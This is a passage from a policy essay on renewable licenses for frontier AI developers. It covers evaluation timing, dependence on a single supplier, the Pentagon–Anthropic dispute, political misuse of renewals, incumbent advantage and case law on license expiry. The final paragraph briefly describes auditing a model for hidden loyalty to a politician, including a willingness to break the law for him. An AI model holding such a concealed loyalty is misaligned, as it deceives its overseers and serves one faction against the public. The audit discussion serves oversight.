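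Officials may use short renewals to avoid hard decisions, and a series of short renewals would work like a hold-over rule. The regulator should therefore be able to give a developer only one short renewal before it has to choose between full renewal and refusal. It should also state in writing what the developer must do during that short renewal.

Independent evaluations help only if members of Congress receive them in time. If the regulator reports to Congress by 1 April, outside evaluators should deliver their findings by 1 March, with a public version and a secret annex for details that could help an attacker. The evaluators should answer questions that Congress set two years earlier, so that a developer cannot choose the topics on which it looks good. In September 2023, the privacy board's majority recommended that a court approve searches of Section 702 data for Americans' messages.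 The House rejected the warrant amendment the following April, but members had to vote on a specific proposal with the evidence in front of them.

The evaluators also need protection. In January 2025, President Trump removed the privacy board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum 15 months before Section 702 was next due to expire. A licensing statute should assign evaluations to at least two bodies, one of which reports to Congress. If neither delivered a report by the deadline, the fast-track resolution should be able to extend the statute by only six months. Members who wanted the full two years would then have a reason to defend the evaluators. But a president who wanted development to stop could disable both bodies, so Congress should still be able to pass a longer renewal by ordinary bill.

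Recorded votes would let voters see who voted to renew the statute. The *Armed Forces Act 2021* requires each House to approve a yearly order by resolution, but a resolution can pass without a record of how each member voted. In Congress, one-fifth of the members present can already demand a recorded vote, and the fast-track rules could require one every time. Members who had to defend their votes in public might ask more questions first. Yet a member who fears that an industry will fund her opponent may be more willing to vote against renewal if her vote isn't recorded. A recorded vote also reveals little when almost everyone votes the same way.

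An opposition member could chair the committee that prepares the vote. The House of Commons does this with its Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending. The chair has a motive to look for failures and can summon the officials responsible. In Congress, the majority party chairs nearly all committees, so a joint committee with equal numbers from each party and two chairs would be more realistic. Each chair should be able to call witnesses and obtain documents without the other's agreement.

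This would help most when the president's party was protecting a developer, and little if both parties had become attached to the industry, as both main British parties are to the army. The committee should therefore also hear from people with an interest in seeing a license refused, such as rival companies, unions and safety researchers, much as the merchants of Liverpool made the case against the East India Company. Rivals will exaggerate, but they also know where a developer's problems are likely to be.

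### Dependence on the license holder

None of these procedures will help much if the country cannot do without the developer. A senator who believes that refusal would shut down hospitals will vote to renew, however thorough the evaluation was. The problem grows over time because each renewal gives customers more confidence to build their work around the same models.

How well competitors could replace a developer depends on its market share and their spare capacity. If a developer handles a share *m* of all use and each competitor could increase its output by a fraction *s*, the competitors together could take over *s*(1 − *m*)/*m* of the developer's work. With 20% spare capacity, they could replace 30% of the work of a developer with a 40% share, and 80% of the work of one with a 20% share. They could replace all of a developer's work only if its share was about 17% or less. Chips taken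 back from the unlicensed developer would help, provided suppliers could transfer them quickly and the competitors' models could do the same jobs.

Congress could require hospitals, power companies and government agencies to keep a second AI supplier for essential work and to switch to it for a day twice a year. The test would reveal software that runs on only one company's models. The regulator could then tell Congress before each vote which services would fail if a given developer lost its license. Small hospitals would need help paying for the spare capacity. The requirement would also send business to other large developers, but that is better than depending on one.

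The government should apply the strictest rule to itself by barring any agency from using one company's models for a task the agency could not perform without them. If the army or the intelligence agencies relied on a single developer, their leaders would tell Congress in secret hearings that it had to renew the developer's license, and members could hardly check that claim.

Second suppliers would not help if the whole statute lapsed, because every American developer would lose its license on the same day. The 60 days of continued service would give customers some protection, and open-weight models that they run themselves could handle part of the work. For a longer dispute, Congress would need the partial renewal described above. It would stop what the developers' executives want most, frontier training and the internal use of unreleased models, while keeping existing public services running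 for hospitals and other customers.

### Signs that renewal has become routine

A long run of approvals does not by itself show that renewal has become a formality. Suppose five to ten developers renewed their licenses every two years. With eight developers and a 5% chance of refusal for each, a full cycle would pass without a refusal about two times in three. Observers would need many years of results to learn anything from the approval rate alone.

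Changes in the conditions are more informative. A regulator that examines a fast-moving industry closely will find something to add, drop or tighten in most licenses. If the new licenses repeat the old ones word for word after two cycles, officials are probably copying them. Observers should also compare the questions members ask from one vote to the next. The question Rosser had to repeat in 2015 concerned the central purpose of the renewal, and a similar gap in an AI debate would be a bad sign however long the debate lasted.

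Dates are an easy way to check whether an evaluation could have informed the committee's vote. An evaluation that arrives after the vote cannot have influenced it, and one that arrives the evening before leaves most members too little time to read it.

Lenders and customers have money at stake, so their behavior may be better evidence than speeches of whether a license could really be refused. Suppose lenders put the chance of refusal at 5% and expect to lose 30% of a loan if it happens. They should charge about 1.5% of the loan per renewal to cover that risk, or 0.75 percentage points of extra interest a year on a two-year license. If a developer borrows at the same rate as a similar company that needs no license, lenders probably regard renewal as certain, as do hospitals that stop testing their second supplier.

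The clearest sign that renewal is becoming a formality is a proposal to make it rarer or remove it. Broadcasters went from three-year licenses to eight-year ones, the army from a yearly Act to a yearly order, and the East India Company from a twenty-year charter to one with no end date. Each change had a respectable explanation, usually that the reviews were costly and seldom led to a refusal. A developer that asks for a ten-year license on those grounds may be right that the reviews are a burden. Before agreeing, Congress should ask its evaluators what problems the last three reviews found and whether the company fixed them before or after the deadline.

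## Keep renewal from being used against critics or for incumbents

A developer that believes it could lose its license will do a lot to keep it. Regulators need that leverage over dangerous companies, but politicians could also use it against companies that have merely annoyed them. Large developers may come to like licensing if smaller rivals find it harder to qualify.

### A president's control over releases

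The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argued in August 2026 that President Trump had already gained this kind of power without a licensing statute. When OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 in June, it told the government which partners had access. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In early August, the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for such models but did not publish it.

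Without public rules, the think tank warns, a president could give the Republican National Committee, but not the Democrats, early access to a new model before an election. He could also hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family had invested. The public might never find out about either. Both examples are hypothetical, and the think tank accepts that another administration might also have restricted Anthropic's Mythos.

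The administration's answer is the disclaimer in Trump's order of 2 June that cooperation is voluntary. However, a company that has just seen a competitor lose two products in an afternoon may not feel free to refuse. A licensing statute would at least make the rules public, but it would also require developers to get permission and let officials withhold it at each renewal.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

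In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed, except for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, because it did not think Claude was safe for either. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop both exceptions. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for adversaries who might sabotage government systems. He also said he might declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide its services.

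Anthropic publicly refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the source for this account.

Lin accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. But she found that the government had gone much further, probably to punish Anthropic for criticizing it in the press, which would violate the First Amendment. Her evidence included department records citing the company's "hostile manner through the press". She also found that the designation probably went beyond what the statute allowed. Anthropic had received no notice or chance to respond, and the department had skipped steps that Congress required,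 including considering milder measures.

The Pentagon had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge a second designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, that court refused to suspend the designation. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

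The final rulings also went in opposite directions. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic in the California case and called the government's record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy, and had given it a chance to contest the decision (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat.

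The majority also excused procedural gaps because the war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government opposed the request on 18 November.

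Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, defending the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), writes that the military cannot plan around a critical supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, a decision Anthropic had said it would respect, but it does not explain why a company that makes uniforms should have to stop using Claude to answer its customers' questions.

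The dispute concerned government contracts, and Anthropic could still train models and sell them to the public. The same tactics would have been more powerful if a license had been at stake, and they might have been harder to challenge. Two courts disagreed about the government's motive even though the president and the secretary had attacked the company in writing. If officials had said nothing and let a license expire, Lin would have had much less evidence of retaliation.

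### Threats to broadcasters

American broadcasters hold fixed-term licenses, and officials have threatened them even though the law has made renewal very hard to refuse since 1996. In September 2025, the ABC host Jimmy Kimmel made remarks about the killing of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist. Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, suggested on a podcast that broadcasters should act or face trouble from his agency. Nexstar and Sinclair, which own many ABC affiliates, dropped Kimmel's show, and ABC suspended it. The show returned to the network within a week, after a public outcry.

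In March 2026, Carr warned broadcasters whose war coverage he considered false to change course before their licenses came up for renewal. In April, the commission ordered the stations ABC owns to apply for renewal years before their licenses were due to expire. Raul (2026), who signed a brief supporting Anthropic in the case, writes in *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* that the attacks on Anthropic use the same language as earlier ones on broadcasters, law firms and universities.

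The Kimmel case is imperfect evidence about expiry dates. Nexstar also needed the commission's approval for a large merger, which may have worried it more than its licenses did. Broadcasters' main product is speech, so their critics in government have more to object to. But the owners gave in to a threat that the commission would have struggled to carry out in court, which suggests that strict renewal criteria are not enough.

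The order to ABC's stations points to a weakness in the early reviews proposed for AI licenses. If the regulator could demand an early review at any time, it could threaten a developer that criticized the president, whatever the license's expiry date. The statute should therefore list the only events that can trigger an early review.

### Donations at renewal time

Legislators can misuse renewal too. The tax scholar Rebecca Kysar argues in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that expiring tax breaks help members of Congress raise money. A company that wins a permanent tax break has little reason to keep donating to the members who granted it. If the break expires every few years, the company has to lobby and donate again each time, so members have a reason to keep the extensions short. Congress created a tax credit for research in 1981, for example, and extended it more than a dozen times before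 making it permanent in 2015.

A developer would have more to lose than a company with an expiring tax credit, because it could not train frontier models without a license. If the statute came up for renewal every two years, legislators would have five chances in a decade to ask developers for campaign help or a data center in their district, compared with one or two if it came up every eight years.

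But companies already spend heavily on politics without a license to protect. In 2025, technology investors and AI executives committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules. Legislators can also threaten to change a permanent law whenever they want attention from donors. Expiry adds to this pressure mainly because a legislator can carry out the threat by blocking a renewal bill instead of having to pass a new one.

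Congress could bar license holders from giving to super PACs, groups that campaign independently of a candidate, as it already bars federal contractors. Corporations cannot donate to federal candidates, but most can give unlimited amounts to super PACs. The ban would close the most direct route for developers' money into federal elections, though executives could still give their own. It would also stop developers from paying for campaigns against a member who was abusing the renewal vote.

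### Protection for established companies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who often criticize claims about AI, argued in a 2023 essay that licensing is neither feasible nor effective against AI risks. As training gets cheaper, a regulator trying to keep a given capability from spreading would have to control more people each year. Licensing would also concentrate the industry in a few companies, so a flaw in one widely used model could affect everyone who relied on it.

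*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), by Neel Guha and colleagues, adds that large companies can bear the costs of a license more easily than their challengers and may help write the standards. Suppose an audit and the staff to prepare for it cost $20 million a year. That would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, but 4% for a startup with $500 million in annual revenue.

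The usual reply is to set a high size threshold. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, requires outside verification only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. A startup under such a threshold would need no license, but it might find a cheaper way to train a dangerous model, which nobody would review. Congress could apply the revenue and spending test to most companies and keep a compute threshold for anyone planning an unusually large training run. A challenger would then need a license only when it was about to compete at the frontier, which is when established companies would most want to slow it down.

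A shortage of auditors could also favor incumbents. If only three firms can do the work and the largest developers have booked them for a year, a new company would have to wait a year for the audit it needs to apply. The regulator could require licensed auditors to reserve some capacity for first-time applicants, and could publish each auditor's waiting time.

Narayanan and Kapoor's point about falling costs is stronger against attempts to stop a technology from spreading than against a license meant to prevent a coup. If cheaper training gave many groups similar models, insiders would lose some of their advantage, although dangers such as biological weapons could grow. The point about concentration is harder to answer, because the license makes the remaining companies more powerful each time it keeps one out.

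Expiry does help challengers in one respect. When licenses are permanent and the standards rise, older companies often keep their licenses and only new applicants have to meet the higher standards. If every license expires after two years, the largest developer has to pass the same test as the newest.

### What the courts protect when a license ends

A company has strong procedural rights if the government revokes its license during the term. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, begin with *Bell v. Burson*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. Georgia suspended the licenses of uninsured drivers after an accident unless they put up money to cover possible damages, without first considering whether they could have been at fault. The Court held that the state had to give drivers a hearing on that question before taking their licenses.

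Courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure a company is due. They weigh the importance of what the company could lose, the risk of a mistake and how much extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of those safeguards. In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterward. The Supreme Court has allowed officials to seize spoiled food without a prior hearing, and Mark and Scher expect judges to treat an imminently dangerous model similarly.

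A developer whose license lapses may have far fewer rights. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a Wisconsin state university did not renew professor David Roth's one-year contract and gave no reason. The Court held that he had no right to a hearing, because his contract promised him nothing after the year ended. Mark and Scher therefore suggest that licenses should lapse without timely renewal, so that developers don't acquire an indefinite entitlement. That would help a vindictive president as much as a regulator that suspected a plot.

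On the same day, the Court decided *Perry v. Sindermann*, another case about a teacher. Robert Sindermann had taught in Texas state colleges for ten years on short contracts. After he publicly criticized his college's governing board, it declined to renew him. The Court held that a college may not refuse renewal in retaliation for speech, even if the teacher has no right to the job. It also held that a long practice of renewing contracts could amount to an unwritten promise. If the regulator kept renewing every developer's license for ten years, a court might conclude that the regulator had made a similar promise.

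| How the license ends | Hearing beforehand | Claim of retaliation for speech |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation during the term | Required, except in an emergency | Available |
| Agency refuses renewal, and the law requires renewal when listed criteria are met | Probably required | Available |
| Agency refuses renewal, and the law promises nothing | Probably not required | Available, but harder to prove |
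| The whole licensing statute expires | Not required | Very unlikely to succeed |

Free speech law may limit the licensing system. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and the text that people produce with a model. They doubt that it protects model weights, which give instructions to a machine instead of expressing ideas to people. The Supreme Court has not settled any of this. If a court did find protected speech, requiring a license to release a model would be a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. Training and private internal use should be easier to regulate, since restricting them doesn't stop a message from reaching an audience.

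Mark and Scher list four conditions that a licensing scheme of this kind must meet: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. The last conflicts with putting the burden of proof on the developer. But a rule that regulates the time, place or manner of speech without regard to its content doesn't need these safeguards, so Congress could make developers prove facts about their conduct, such as that their activity records are complete and their weights are secure. The regulator would carry the burden if it refused renewal because of what a model writes.

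Some refusals to renew would depend on the content of a model's output, for example if it gave instructions for making a biological weapon. The government would then have to show that its rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few rules pass that test, but Mark and Scher think this one could, because the Court has upheld limits on speech that helped terrorist groups.

### Safeguards and what they cost

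The criteria in the statute will protect a critic only if the regulator must renew every developer that meets them. Officials then could not refuse a company for opposing the president. But the developer would also gain a right to a hearing, which takes time, and the regulator would have to renew a company even if it distrusted the company for a reason not on the list. New dangers will appear between votes, so the regulator should be able to add criteria by a general rule that applies to each developer from its next term.

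The regulator should publish its reasons for approvals as well as refusals. Favoritism is easier to spot when outsiders can see that two companies had the same gap in their records and only one lost its license. But published reasons can also reveal a company's security weaknesses to attackers, or reveal to a plotter how inspectors found him. Those details could go into a secret annex for the judges and both chairs of the congressional committee. Officials who have to defend every sentence in public may still become reluctant to refuse anyone.

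If all licenses expired on the same date, no official could schedule a critic's renewal for the weeks before an election, but the reviews would be shallower because the regulator would have to do them all at once. Staggered dates can give much of the same protection if the regulator draws the order by lot, cannot change it afterward, and makes no renewal decisions in the three months before a federal election.

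Court review has to be fast to be useful. The D.C. Circuit ruled 200 days after Anthropic filed its case there. Under the timetable proposed for AI licenses, a developer would learn of a refusal 90 days before expiry, so a case of that length would leave it without a license for 110 days. A special panel of judges could have 60 days to decide. Lin issued her first ruling within a month of the government's announcements, which suggests such a deadline is realistic, though judges in a hurry may misunderstand technical evidence. If a case ran late, the judges should be able to let public services continue, but not the internal use of unreleased models. Otherwise, a company with something to hide could sue to gain time, and the lawsuit would work like a hold-over rule.

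The statute should forbid license conditions on a model's political content, as well as informal requests to change it. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand such changes before approving a release, and Trump has already issued an executive order against "woke AI" in federal agencies. A developer should be able to report such a request to the court and to Congress without risking its license.

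A careless ban on grading a model's opinions could block the audits that matter most. To find out whether a model is secretly loyal to a politician, evaluators have to ask it about him and check whether it would break the law for him but not for his opponents. The statute should let them test whom a model obeys while forbidding them to grade its opinions. Loyalty and opinion will sometimes be hard to tell apart. A model that praises the president in every answer may have a hidden loyalty, or it may only have picked up a bias from its training data, so the regulator could not refuse renewal because of the praise alone.
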